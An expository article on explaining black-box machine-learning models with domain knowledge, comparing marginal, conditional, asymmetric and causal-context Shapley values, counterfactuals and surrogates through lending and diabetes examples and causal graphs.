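# Using domain knowledge to explain black-box models: causal graphs, knowledge graphs and interpretable surrogates

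## What does outside knowledge add to an explanation of a black box?

In machine learning, a black box is a trained model whose predictions people can obtain but whose computation they cannot readily follow. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees are the usual examples. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. Most post-hoc methods use only the model and some data. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) argues that this limits them, because they can show that an input matters to the output but leave readers to work out why from their own knowledge of the field. Other methods put some of that knowledge into the explanation, often as a graph of how the data arose or as a body of expert concepts and facts.

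Lending is a convenient example, partly because two US credit statutes require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020). *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank's model adds the salary to five times the balance, and the bank lends if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000, so the bank refuses. A formula this short hardly needs explaining, but suppose the applicant and the loan officer see only inputs and decisions. The reader, who has the formula, can then check each explanation against it.

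### Three explanations of one refusal

An attribution gives each input a score for its share in the prediction. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce them with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay one employee fairly, compare the profit with and without that person for every possible group of colleagues, and take a weighted average of the differences. With inputs in place of employees, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

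$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

A model needs a value for every input, so treating an input as absent requires deciding what "absent" means. Chen and colleagues explain that the usual choice is to fill in the missing values from other people's records and average the model's outputs. Those records can come from everybody, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs that are present, and the two choices can give different scores.

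Suppose the averages for the refused applicant come out as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Share of cases the model approves |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.60 |
| salary only | 0.50 |
| balance only | 0.20 |
| both | 0.00 |

Two inputs have two possible orderings, each with weight one half. Salary lowers the approval rate by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.15. Balance lowers the rate by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.45. The two values add up to −0.60, exactly the gap between the average applicant and this one, and the applicant learns that the balance accounts for three quarters of it.

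A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have given a different prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that they would have had the loan at £45,000. The applicant above would hear that either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would have been enough. Each statement holds every other input constant. Wachter and colleagues point out that producing one doesn't require knowing the causal structure of the world.

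The remaining form is a surrogate, an interpretable model fitted to the black box's predictions rather than the true outcomes. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the types that researchers generally accept as interpretable. A surrogate can cover all applicants or only those close to one person. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), builds the second kind by giving nearby cases more weight in the fitting. For the refused applicant, a small decision tree might refuse anyone with a balance under $30,000 and a salary under $100,000, and approve everyone else. That tree is right about this applicant but wrong about someone with a salary of $90,000 and a balance of $28,000, whose total is $230,000 and who gets the loan.

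All three answers come from querying the model, but some facts can't be learned that way. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit scores of male applicants and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected, but her credit score played no part because the bank never looked at it. Yet SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, tends to divide the responsibility about equally between her gender and her credit. If gender and credit are independent, and men and women are equally common, as are good and bad credit, the approval rate is 0.25 overall. It drops to zero once either Alice's gender or her bad credit is included, so each receives a Shapley value of −0.125.

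A second bank might check credit first and then reject any women who passed. It would approve exactly the same people as the first bank, so no set of inputs would distinguish the two. Yet the first bank refused Alice because of her gender, while the second would have refused her because of her credit. Explaining her case therefore requires knowledge of how the bank makes its decisions, which has to come from outside the table of inputs and decisions.

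### What a causal graph contains

A causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects in the data-generating process, the real-world mechanism that produced the inputs and outcomes. For lending, a very simple one might be:

$$\text{gift}\;\rightarrow\;\text{balance}\;\leftarrow\;\text{salary}\;\rightarrow\;\text{repayment}$$

Suppose that salaries and gifts from relatives both add to people's bank balances, and that gifts are unrelated to salaries. People with higher salaries repay loans more reliably, but neither gifts nor balances affect repayment.

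A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable in the causal graph. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) writes the equation for variable $X_i$ as $X_i := f_i(\mathbf{PA}_i, U_i)$, where $\mathbf{PA}_i$ are the variable's direct causes and $U_i$ is random noise. Karimi and colleagues assume that applicants save 30% of their salary and that the rest of their balance comes from other, unspecified sources. If gifts are the only other source, the refused applicant's $25,000 balance consists of $22,500 in savings and a $2,500 gift.

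The equations let us work out what an action would do. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value and cuts the influence of its usual causes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as deleting every arrow in the graph that points into the variable. Under do(salary = $80,000), the balance equation still holds, so the balance rises to $26,500 and the bank's total to $212,500. Under do(balance = $30,000), perhaps because a friend tops up the account, the salary stays the same because no arrow runs from balance to salary. The total reaches $225,000 and the bank lends, even though the chance of repayment has not changed.

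By contrast, someone who only observes that an applicant has $30,000 in the bank should raise their estimates of the applicant's salary and chance of repayment. The balance predicts repayment but does not cause it. Data alone usually cannot show whether a variable causes an outcome or merely predicts it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with two genes that have the same strong correlation with a trait. Silencing gene A reduces the trait because the gene is a cause of it, while silencing gene B has no effect because gene B and the trait only share a cause.

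Balance is a collider in the graph, meaning a variable with two or more causes, and those causes become associated with each other once we know its value. Among applicants with a balance of exactly $25,000, one whose gift was $2,500 must earn $75,000, and one whose gift was $10,000 must earn $50,000. Larger gifts in this group therefore go with smaller salaries and worse repayment, even though gifts don't reduce anyone's ability to repay. An attribution method that considers the gift with the balance already known will count a larger gift against the applicant. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulated medical data, where ordinary Shapley values made a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes. The breakfast had raised the patient's blood glucose, so diabetes had less of the reading to explain.

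The association is real, so more data would not remove it, and a good predictor will use it. The graph prevents a misreading by showing that taking a gift away would not improve anyone's repayment. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should report such an association, depending on whether they want it to describe the model or the world.

### Why a knowledge graph is not a causal graph

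Knowledge graphs also consist of nodes and arrows. *Knowledge Graph Structure as Prompt* (2024) defines one as a directed graph in which every edge has a relation label. The nodes are entities, and the labels can be any relations the domain needs, such as "employs", "is located in" or "treats". An ontology supplies the concepts behind the entries. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (Confalonieri and Guizzardi, 2023) uses the example of a university, with the axioms that every researcher is a person with a PhD and every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. A program given these axioms and the fact that Mike is a professor can deduce that Mike has a PhD.

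A bank's ontology might record that a savings account is a kind of deposit account and a deposit account is a kind of asset. A program can then deduce that a refused applicant with a savings account owns assets, or describe the account balance to the applicant in broader terms. It cannot deduce what a pay rise would do to the balance, because "is a kind of" orders concepts by generality and has no equation that one could replace with a constant to model an intervention. *CSQL* (2026) describes knowledge graphs and ontologies in general as mature tools for storing assertions and drawing deductions, but notes that they have no built-in semantics for interventions.

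Causal graphs and knowledge graphs also differ in what a missing link means. Anyone who leaves an arrow out of a causal graph is claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another, and the calculations above relied on several such claims. A link is often missing from a knowledge graph only because nobody has recorded it.

Some knowledge graphs have edges for causal relations, and *causalgraph* (2023) presents a software package that stores whole causal graphs inside knowledge graphs, recording the confidence in each edge, its time lag and its creator. This is a good way to store causal claims, but to predict the effect of an intervention from them, someone still has to vouch that the list of causes is complete enough and supply the equations or the data to estimate them.

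### Four places where knowledge can enter

Beckh and colleagues sort the literature by whether knowledge is used to train the model, used in the explanation method, or taken from the explanations and fed back into the model. When the model already exists and nobody may change it, it is more useful to divide the literature more finely, by which step of the explanation the knowledge affects.

Outside knowledge can determine the terms in which an explanation is written. Ribeiro and colleagues separate the inputs a model uses from the terms people read in the explanation, so that a text classifier running on long numerical vectors can be explained in words. In *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022) imagine a patient at risk of diabetes for whom advice about grams of blood sugar per litre means little, but who could use advice about running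 longer and losing weight. They add that one may instead want an explanation in terms the user does *not* already have, because it would teach them more. Either way, the choice of terms limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", an explanation that can only point to patches of the picture cannot express that.

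Domain knowledge can also restrict the inputs used to probe the model. Attributions, counterfactuals and local surrogates all rely on invented applicants, some of whom are impossible or useless. Jeyasothy and colleagues describe two remedies for counterfactuals. One excludes certain candidates, such as those that would require the applicant to become younger. The other keeps every candidate but penalises those that violate known causal relations, such as a larger budget with a smaller salary.

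A third possibility is to build the knowledge into the rule that shares out credit or picks the surrogate. Jeyasothy and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\underset{e}{\arg\min}\;\mathrm{agg}\bigl(\text{penalty}_x(e),\;\text{incompatibility}_x(e,E)\bigr)$$

where $e$ is a candidate explanation for input $x$ and $E$ is the expert's knowledge. For a surrogate, the penalty measures how badly it imitates the black box. The incompatibility can be the number of inputs it uses that the expert did not list, and "agg" is whatever function combines the two, for example a weighted sum.

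Suppose another lender's model relies partly on postcodes, which its credit experts do not regard as a proper ground for lending. A surrogate that includes the postcode disagrees with the model on 5% of applicants, and one that omits it disagrees on 20%. If incompatibility with the experts' knowledge has a weight of 0.1, the first surrogate has a total penalty of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 and is chosen over the second, which has a penalty of 0.20. If the weight is 0.2, the first surrogate's penalty rises to 0.25 and the second is chosen. The explanation then omits the postcode because the experts did not expect it, even though the model still relies on it.

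Finally, someone can use domain knowledge to check an explanation after it is finished. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to the message headers and have no connection with either subject, so any reader could see that something was wrong. If the method had penalised words unrelated to religion, the same classifier might have looked sensible. Using domain knowledge to select the explanation can therefore hide a conflict between model and expert that a later check would reveal.

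### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity is the degree to which a surrogate's outputs agree with those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. Guidotti and colleagues measure it with the same statistics as accuracy, but with the black box's answers in place of the true ones. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person, whether or not it is true of the model. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the parts of a text that an explanation highlights with the parts that human annotators marked.

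A surrogate that an expert finds plausible can have lower fidelity than one the expert would reject. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply to the Old Boys' Club Bank, 30 of each have good credit, and the bank lends only to the 30 men with good credit. The surrogate "approve anyone with good credit" would seem reasonable to a credit officer, but its fidelity is 70% because it disagrees with the bank about 30 women. The surrogate "refuse all women, and approve men with good credit" has 100% fidelity, but an officer who believes that the bank lends on merit may well take it for a mistake. An expert who insisted that a lending rule use only financial inputs would rule out the second surrogate and keep the first.

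The stated set of inputs matters too. On the 50 men alone, the rule about credit agrees with the bank every time.

An explanation with perfect fidelity matches all of a model's outputs, but it can still be wrong about how the model reached them. The rule "Check the credit score, then refuse any women who remain" also matches the bank on all 100 applicants, yet it gives the wrong reason for Alice's refusal. Researchers use a separate word, faithfulness, for agreement with the process itself. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. The same paper considers a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggests that this may be the worst case. Faithfulness is harder to measure than fidelity because nobody can observe the process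 directly. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

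## Should an explanation describe the model or the world?

Shapley values depend on whose records fill in for the absent inputs. Write $x_S$ for the applicant's own values on a set of inputs $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for all the other inputs. The marginal expectation takes the other inputs from everybody's records:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional expectation takes them only from people who match the applicant on the inputs in $S$:

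$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Many authors call the marginal version interventional and the conditional version observational. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. Salaries and bank balances are not independent, and neither are most things a lender or hospital records.

Whether an explanation describes the model or the world can determine whether an input counts as relevant. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs that always have the same value. The model returns the first and ignores the second. Suppose the first input records whether a loan applicant earns more than $90,000, and the second whether they hold a premium card that the bank issues to exactly the people who earn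 that much. Half of applicants do, and the bank lends to all of them without considering the card.

For an approved applicant, the scores must add up to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average approval rate of 0.5. Under the conditional expectation, learning about the card first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because every cardholder earns enough. Learning about it after the salary adds nothing. The card's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, the same as the salary's. Under the marginal expectation, the card adds nothing in either order, so the salary's value is 0.5.

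The conditional result seems to break a rule often cited in favour of Shapley values, that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that the rule applies to the function $v$, not the model $f$. The card does change $v$ if $v$ is a conditional expectation.

Imperfect correlation has a similar but milder effect. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional scores for a linear model with two standardised inputs whose correlation is $\rho$. If the model ignores the first input, $x_1$, and gives the second a weight of $\beta$, the first still receives a score of $\rho\beta x_1/2$. With a weight of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a person one standard deviation above average on both inputs, the unused input gets 0.4 and the used one gets 0.6.

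In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare marginal and conditional scores on a US health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. The marginal scores gave body mass index no credit. Because it is correlated with the model's inputs, the conditional scores gave it some credit, and those inputs became relatively less important.

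### The case for describing the model

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional version a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the entries typed into the program. A higher salary may raise a person's bank balance, but typing a higher salary into the form leaves the balance entry unchanged. The calculation depends on only one causal fact, which is that the entries cause the program's output. If someone sets the entries in $S$ by hand, the other entries keep their usual distribution, and the expected output is the marginal expectation.

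This is where the name "interventional" comes from, but it is easy to misread because the intervention changes the form, not the person. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses "causal" only for scores that also account for how the characteristics affect each other in the real world.

This argument applies to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee, who created it, defined its scores with the conditional expectation. Because this is difficult to compute, they assumed that inputs are independent and used the marginal expectation as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional expectation more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that the scores should have been defined with the marginal expectation in the first place, so these attempts made them worse.

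They also ran numerical tests on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They treated each input's weight multiplied by its distance from its mean as the correct attribution, and the marginal scores came closer to this than the conditional scores did. But Chen and colleagues give the same expression as the formula for marginal Shapley values in a linear model. The tests therefore measure how much conditional scores differ from marginal ones, which is useful to know, but they can't show which is right.

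Chen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to an applicant's concerns, using data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value. Then they replaced up to ten inputs, in that order, with the average applicant's values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from marginal scores. This result also follows almost directly from the definitions. In a logistic regression, moving one input to its mean changes the log odds by exactly the size of that input's marginal score, so no other ranking could lower them faster. The experiment is still a reasonable test of whether an explanation shows people which inputs affect the lender's prediction, provided that they can change one input without changing the others.

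The marginal version combines one person's values with another's, which can produce people who could not exist. Rozenfeld's example is a model that uses age and possession of a driving licence, which the marginal calculation may run on a licensed driver under 16. No such person appears in the training data, so the model's output there is a guess. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats this as a serious issue, but also finds a problem with conditional scores, which require a further model of how the inputs are related. Rozenfeld still prefers marginal scores and regards impossible inputs as a practical problem that better methods could partly remedy. That seems too relaxed for models with strongly correlated inputs, because a score based largely on people who could not exist is true to the model in a sense few users would care about.

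### The case for describing the data

A bank might remove ethnicity from its model's inputs but keep postcodes that predict it. The marginal score for ethnicity would be zero because the model never receives it, but the conditional score could be large. Chen and colleagues see this as a use for conditional scores, which can reveal a model's implicit dependence on something its developers deliberately left out, although they add that a plain correlation analysis could also find this dependence.

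Their main example of being "true to the data" comes from biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model whose training favours using few inputs, and ranked the genes by average score. At every cutoff, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 true genes. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which can include a true cause. Conditional scores give that dropped gene some of the credit.

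When the researchers trained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated inputs, the marginal scores recovered about as many true genes as the conditional scores had. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours. Changing the model therefore makes sense if the aim is to learn about genes rather than about one particular Lasso.

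Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, argues that the two camps are answering different questions. Everyone agrees that an explanation should have fidelity, but few say to what. For surrogates, fidelity usually means fidelity to the black box, and a surrogate can have it and still miss the signal in the data. Watson applies the word to explanations in general, where the target is often unspecified. He imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. Jack may be asking what in the model led to this prediction, or what in his body accounts for the disease, assuming that he has it.

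The question about the model is easier to answer, because anyone with access can change Jack's inputs one at a time and watch the output, with no hidden causes to consider. The question about his body has all the usual difficulties of causal inference. Watson recommends marginal measures for auditing a model or tracing a fault, and conditional measures for discovery and planning, where the model is only a tool for studying something else.

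This division of labour is sensible, and it explains why each side could produce experiments in its own favour. But it suggests that conditional scores are a safe guide to the world, which is true only if the correlations in the data reflect causal relationships. Watson himself also wants researchers to build a structural causal model of the system. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) lists a third option besides the marginal and conditional distributions, namely the distribution that would result from intervening on the real characteristics. A small medical example shows why this third option might be necessary.

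### A breakfast that seems to prevent diabetes

In the breakfast example by Martin and Haufe, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether the patient has diabetes ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$). The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but ate one containing an amount $C$ of carbohydrate. The reading follows the equation

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where 15% of patients have diabetes, $C$ has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25, and the noise $U$ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Both $C$ and $U$ are normally distributed. The causal graph is $C \rightarrow G \leftarrow Y$, so glucose is a collider and breakfast has no effect on diabetes.

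Suppose the reading is 130. The odds of diabetes before the test are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. To get the odds after the test, we multiply this by how likely a reading of 130 is with diabetes, divided by how likely it is without.

If nobody knows what the patient ate, breakfast contributes 24 to the reading on average and a variance of $0.4^2\times 25^2=100$, on top of the noise variance of 100. Readings then centre on 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, with a variance of 200 in both cases. The odds are

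$$0.176\times\exp\!\left(\frac{(130-109)^2-(130-149)^2}{2\times 200}\right)=0.176\times e^{0.2}=0.216$$

which is a probability of about 0.18. The reading lies almost halfway between the two centres and so tells the doctor little.

Now suppose the patient ate a small breakfast, with $C=20$. Readings for such patients centre on 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, and the variance is only 100:

$$0.176\times\exp\!\left(\frac{(130-93)^2-(130-133)^2}{2\times 100}\right)=0.176\times e^{6.8}\approx 158$$

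The probability of diabetes is now 0.994. After a large breakfast ($C=100$), the centres are 125 and 165, so the odds are $0.176\times e^{-6}$ and the probability is 0.0004. A large breakfast is enough to explain a reading of 130, but after a small one, diabetes is the only likely explanation.

Martin and Haufe's ordinary Shapley values use the conditional expectation of $Y$ itself, which is what a perfectly trained model would output. There are two orderings. If breakfast comes first it changes nothing, because breakfast alone says nothing about diabetes and the probability stays at 0.15. If it comes second, it moves the probability from 0.177 (the unrounded 0.18) to its final value. For the small breakfast the score is therefore

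$$\phi(C)=\tfrac12(0.15-0.15)+\tfrac12(0.994-0.177)\approx +0.41$$

and for the large one it is $\tfrac12(0.0004-0.177)\approx -0.09$.

An input like $C$ is called a suppressor variable. It improves predictions by removing noise from another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, where one input is the signal plus a disturbance, $x_1=s+d$, and the other is the disturbance alone, $x_2=d$. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, $s=x_1-x_2$. Both inputs therefore have weights of the same size, even though $x_2$ contains none of the signal. Published definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other, and Martin and Haufe choose a causal one, in which a suppressor is an input with a path to the target that contains a collider.

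Switching to the marginal expectation doesn't help. For a model that has learned the probabilities exactly, the marginal score of breakfast is about +0.43 after the small breakfast and −0.23 after the large one, which is further from zero than the conditional score. The marginal calculation combines a reading of 130 with everybody's breakfasts, including many small ones that rarely go with such a reading. This gives a probability of 0.38 when only glucose is present, so adding the large breakfast lowers the probability by more than in the conditional calculation.

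### Intervening on the other inputs

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to treat the input under study differently from the inputs that form its context. The patient's breakfast remains something the doctor observes, but the context becomes something the doctor sets. For an input $X_j$ and a context $S$ they define

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

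The cc-Shapley value (for "causal context") is the average of this quantity over all contexts, with the same weights as an ordinary Shapley value:

$$\phi_{cc}(X_j)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{X_j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\;I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)$$

Breakfast contributes zero in the context of glucose. The intervention do($G$ = 130) deletes the arrows from breakfast and diabetes into glucose, as if someone had written 130 on the chart without taking blood. The reading then depends on neither breakfast nor diabetes, so a large breakfast no longer makes diabetes less likely. The probability of diabetes is 0.15 whatever the patient ate, and $I_{\mathrm{do}(G)}(C)=0.15-0.15=0$. Breakfast also contributes zero on its own, so its cc-Shapley value is zero for every patient.

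The credit given to glucose in the context of breakfast, however, does not change. Nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so setting breakfast has the same consequences as observing it.

| Score | Breakfast, C = 20 | Glucose, C = 20 | Breakfast, C = 100 | Glucose, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.43 | +0.42 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| Conditional | +0.41 | +0.44 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.44 | 0 | −0.06 |

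The scores in the marginal and conditional rows add up, apart from rounding, to the gap between 0.15 and the final probability, but those in the cc-Shapley row do not. For the patient with the small breakfast, the gap is 0.84, and the cc-Shapley scores account for about half of it. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values lack this property, and say that treating an input differently from its context removes the spurious association.

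One might hope to manage without a graph by scoring each input on its own, as $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j]-\mathbb{E}[Y]$. Breakfast would again get zero. This also satisfies a condition proposed in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), that an input should count as important only if it has a statistical dependence on the target. The trouble is that some inputs are informative only in combination. Let $Y=X_1X_2$, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing $X_1$ alone leaves the expected value of $Y$ at zero, and the same goes for $X_2$, but the two together determine $Y$ completely. Scored singly, both look useless. The cc-Shapley value gives each of them $X_1X_2/2$, which is half the credit. (Martin and Haufe print the example with inputs of 0 and 1, but then each input does carry some information alone, because $X_1=0$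 already guarantees that the product is zero.)

### How well the correction has worked

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight inputs and a target, and examined how the importance of one input changed in the context of a second. When the second input acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually moved the first input's coefficient far from its value without the second input, but intervening on it did not change the coefficient. This is encouraging because the program had to infer the causal graphs from the data, using an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. However, the simulated models were linear with non-Gaussian noise, as DirectLiNGAM requires.

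In a second simulation, a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. According to the simulation's equations, the risk is about 12% at an index of 25 and 27% at 35. Body mass index also directly raises blood glucose and average blood sugar, as does diabetes. The ordinary Shapley values showed a high body mass index counting against diabetes, because it explained part of the high readings. The cc-Shapley values restored the correct sign. The ordinary Shapley values' error is more worrying here than in the breakfast example, because it would not look obviously absurd to a reader if the risk factor were unfamiliar.

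The real data were measurements of proteins in cells, for which biologists have a causal graph. The task was to predict the level of one protein, PKA, from seven others. Taken alone, the protein PKC had a slightly positive relation to PKA. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Several colliders lie between PKC and PKA in the graph, so collider bias is a plausible reason for the difference.

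The protein result is weaker evidence than the simulations. Nobody knows the correct importance of PKC, and agreement with the score PKC gets when considered alone is an odd standard for a method justified by the claim that such scores are insufficient. Martin and Haufe also computed both kinds of score on data sampled from a causal model, which they had fitted to the measurements using the published graph, so any error in the graph would carry over to the samples.

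The method also assumes there are no hidden confounders (unrecorded variables that affect two or more recorded ones). Suppose older patients eat smaller breakfasts and are more often diabetic, and nobody records age. Breakfast size would then help predict diabetes, but a causal model fitted to the original graph would treat the two as unrelated and still give breakfast a score of zero. Martin and Haufe call the assumption of unrelated noise "typically an oversimplification" and note that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge.

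Computation also limits the method. Each pairing of an input with a context requires two fitted models, so 20 inputs require about 21 million models without shortcuts. The paper mentions possible approximations but does not test them.

### Should a useful input score zero?

An obvious objection to scoring breakfast at zero is that a good model should use it. Without the breakfast entry, a model can do no better than predict 0.18 for every patient with a reading of 130. The entry lets it separate a patient who almost certainly has diabetes from one who almost certainly doesn't. If the second patient had written 20 on the form instead of 100, the prediction would have jumped from 0.0004 to 0.994. Someone investigating that error would want to know how much the model relies on the breakfast entry, and a score of zero would lead them to look for the cause elsewhere.

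Part of Martin and Haufe's answer is that the information still counts, but towards glucose, the variable whose noise it removes. This is why the same reading of 130 scores +0.44 for one patient and −0.06 for the other. They also acknowledge that they ignore the details of any particular model because they want to describe the process behind the data. They suggest that an accurate model's output could replace $Y$, but this works only to the extent that the model is right.

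The objection is correct about models, and cc-Shapley values do not explain a model in the usual sense. The standard method calculates them without running the model. If one hospital's model uses breakfast and another's ignores it, the two hospitals get identical scores.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that a high score for a protected attribute doesn't necessarily mean the model uses the attribute in the way people fear, because the model may only be using it to remove related variation from other inputs. Suppose a clerical error adds $5,000 to the recorded income of every woman who applies for a loan. An accurate model would use gender to subtract it, so the marginal score for gender would not be zero, and an auditor could easily mistake the correction for a penalty. The paper also notes that counterfactual explanations may include such inputs, called suppressors, even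 though changing them can have no effect on the real outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods in practice do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which can lead people to misjudge a model's performance.

An auditor in that position needs the marginal score to see that the model responds to gender at all, and then a causal graph to find out why. Replacing the marginal score with zero would hide that response. The marginal score also suits an applicant contesting a decision or an engineer tracing a bad entry, since both need to know how the model responds to what is on the form. A conditional score suits a forecaster who wants to know how much learning one fact should change the expected prediction, but it can pick up proxies and informative genes that the model does not use. For a researcher who wants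 to know which measurements carry information about a disease, conditional scores are risky wherever there may be colliders, and cc-Shapley values are the better choice if the graph is trustworthy.

Even then, the score of +0.44 for glucose is no reason to expect that a drug that lowered the reading would treat the disease.

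## How does a causal graph change the credit each input receives?

The cc-Shapley values of Martin and Haufe use a causal graph but never run the model. Several other methods combine a causal graph with the model's outputs. These methods give different amounts of credit to an input that affects a prediction only through other inputs, as a very small example can show.

The bank in the earlier example issues a premium card to exactly those people who earn more than $90,000, and half of its applicants earn that much. The two inputs, whether an applicant earns more than $90,000 and whether they have the card, are coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no, so each has an average of zero. The bank could use a *card model*, which outputs the card input and ignores the salary, or a *salary model*, which outputs the salary input and ignores the card. The two models agree on every applicant, and both output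 +1 for a high earner, which is 1 above average. The causal graph is salary → card, because salary determines who gets a card and having a card doesn't affect salary.

Marginal scores, which fill in the absent inputs from everyone's records, give the card 1 and the salary 0 under the card model, because only the card changes the average output. Under the salary model, the scores are reversed. Conditional scores, which use only the records of people who match on the known inputs, give each input ½ under either model, because learning either input reveals the other and raises the expected output from 0 to 1.

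### Revealing causes before effects

Ordinary Shapley values give every order of the inputs the same weight. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, allow the weights to differ:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_i\cup\{i\})-v(B_i)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order, $B_i$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in that order, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. To favour root causes, $w(\pi)$ is zero for any order in which an effect comes before one of its known causes, and equal for all other orders. The value function $v$ is the conditional expectation.

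In the bank example, the causal graph allows only one order, with the salary before the card. Learning the salary raises the expected output from 0 to 1 under either model, and learning the card then adds nothing. The salary therefore gets a credit of 1 and the card gets 0, even if the bank uses the card model.

Ordinary Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four conditions. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A weighted sum of two models gets the same weighted sum of their scores. An input that never changes $v$ gets zero. Two inputs that always change $v$ by the same amount get equal scores. Asymmetric Shapley values drop only the last condition. Frye and colleagues argue that this condition is too strict when one input determines another, because it requires an equal split even if the user knows which input is the cause and wants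 to give it all the credit.

The method doesn't need a complete graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight inputs, such as education and marital status, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orderings. They averaged the scores over the data so that each measured an input's share of the model's accuracy. Sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, worth about 3% of the accuracy. They attribute this to sex predicting marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income.

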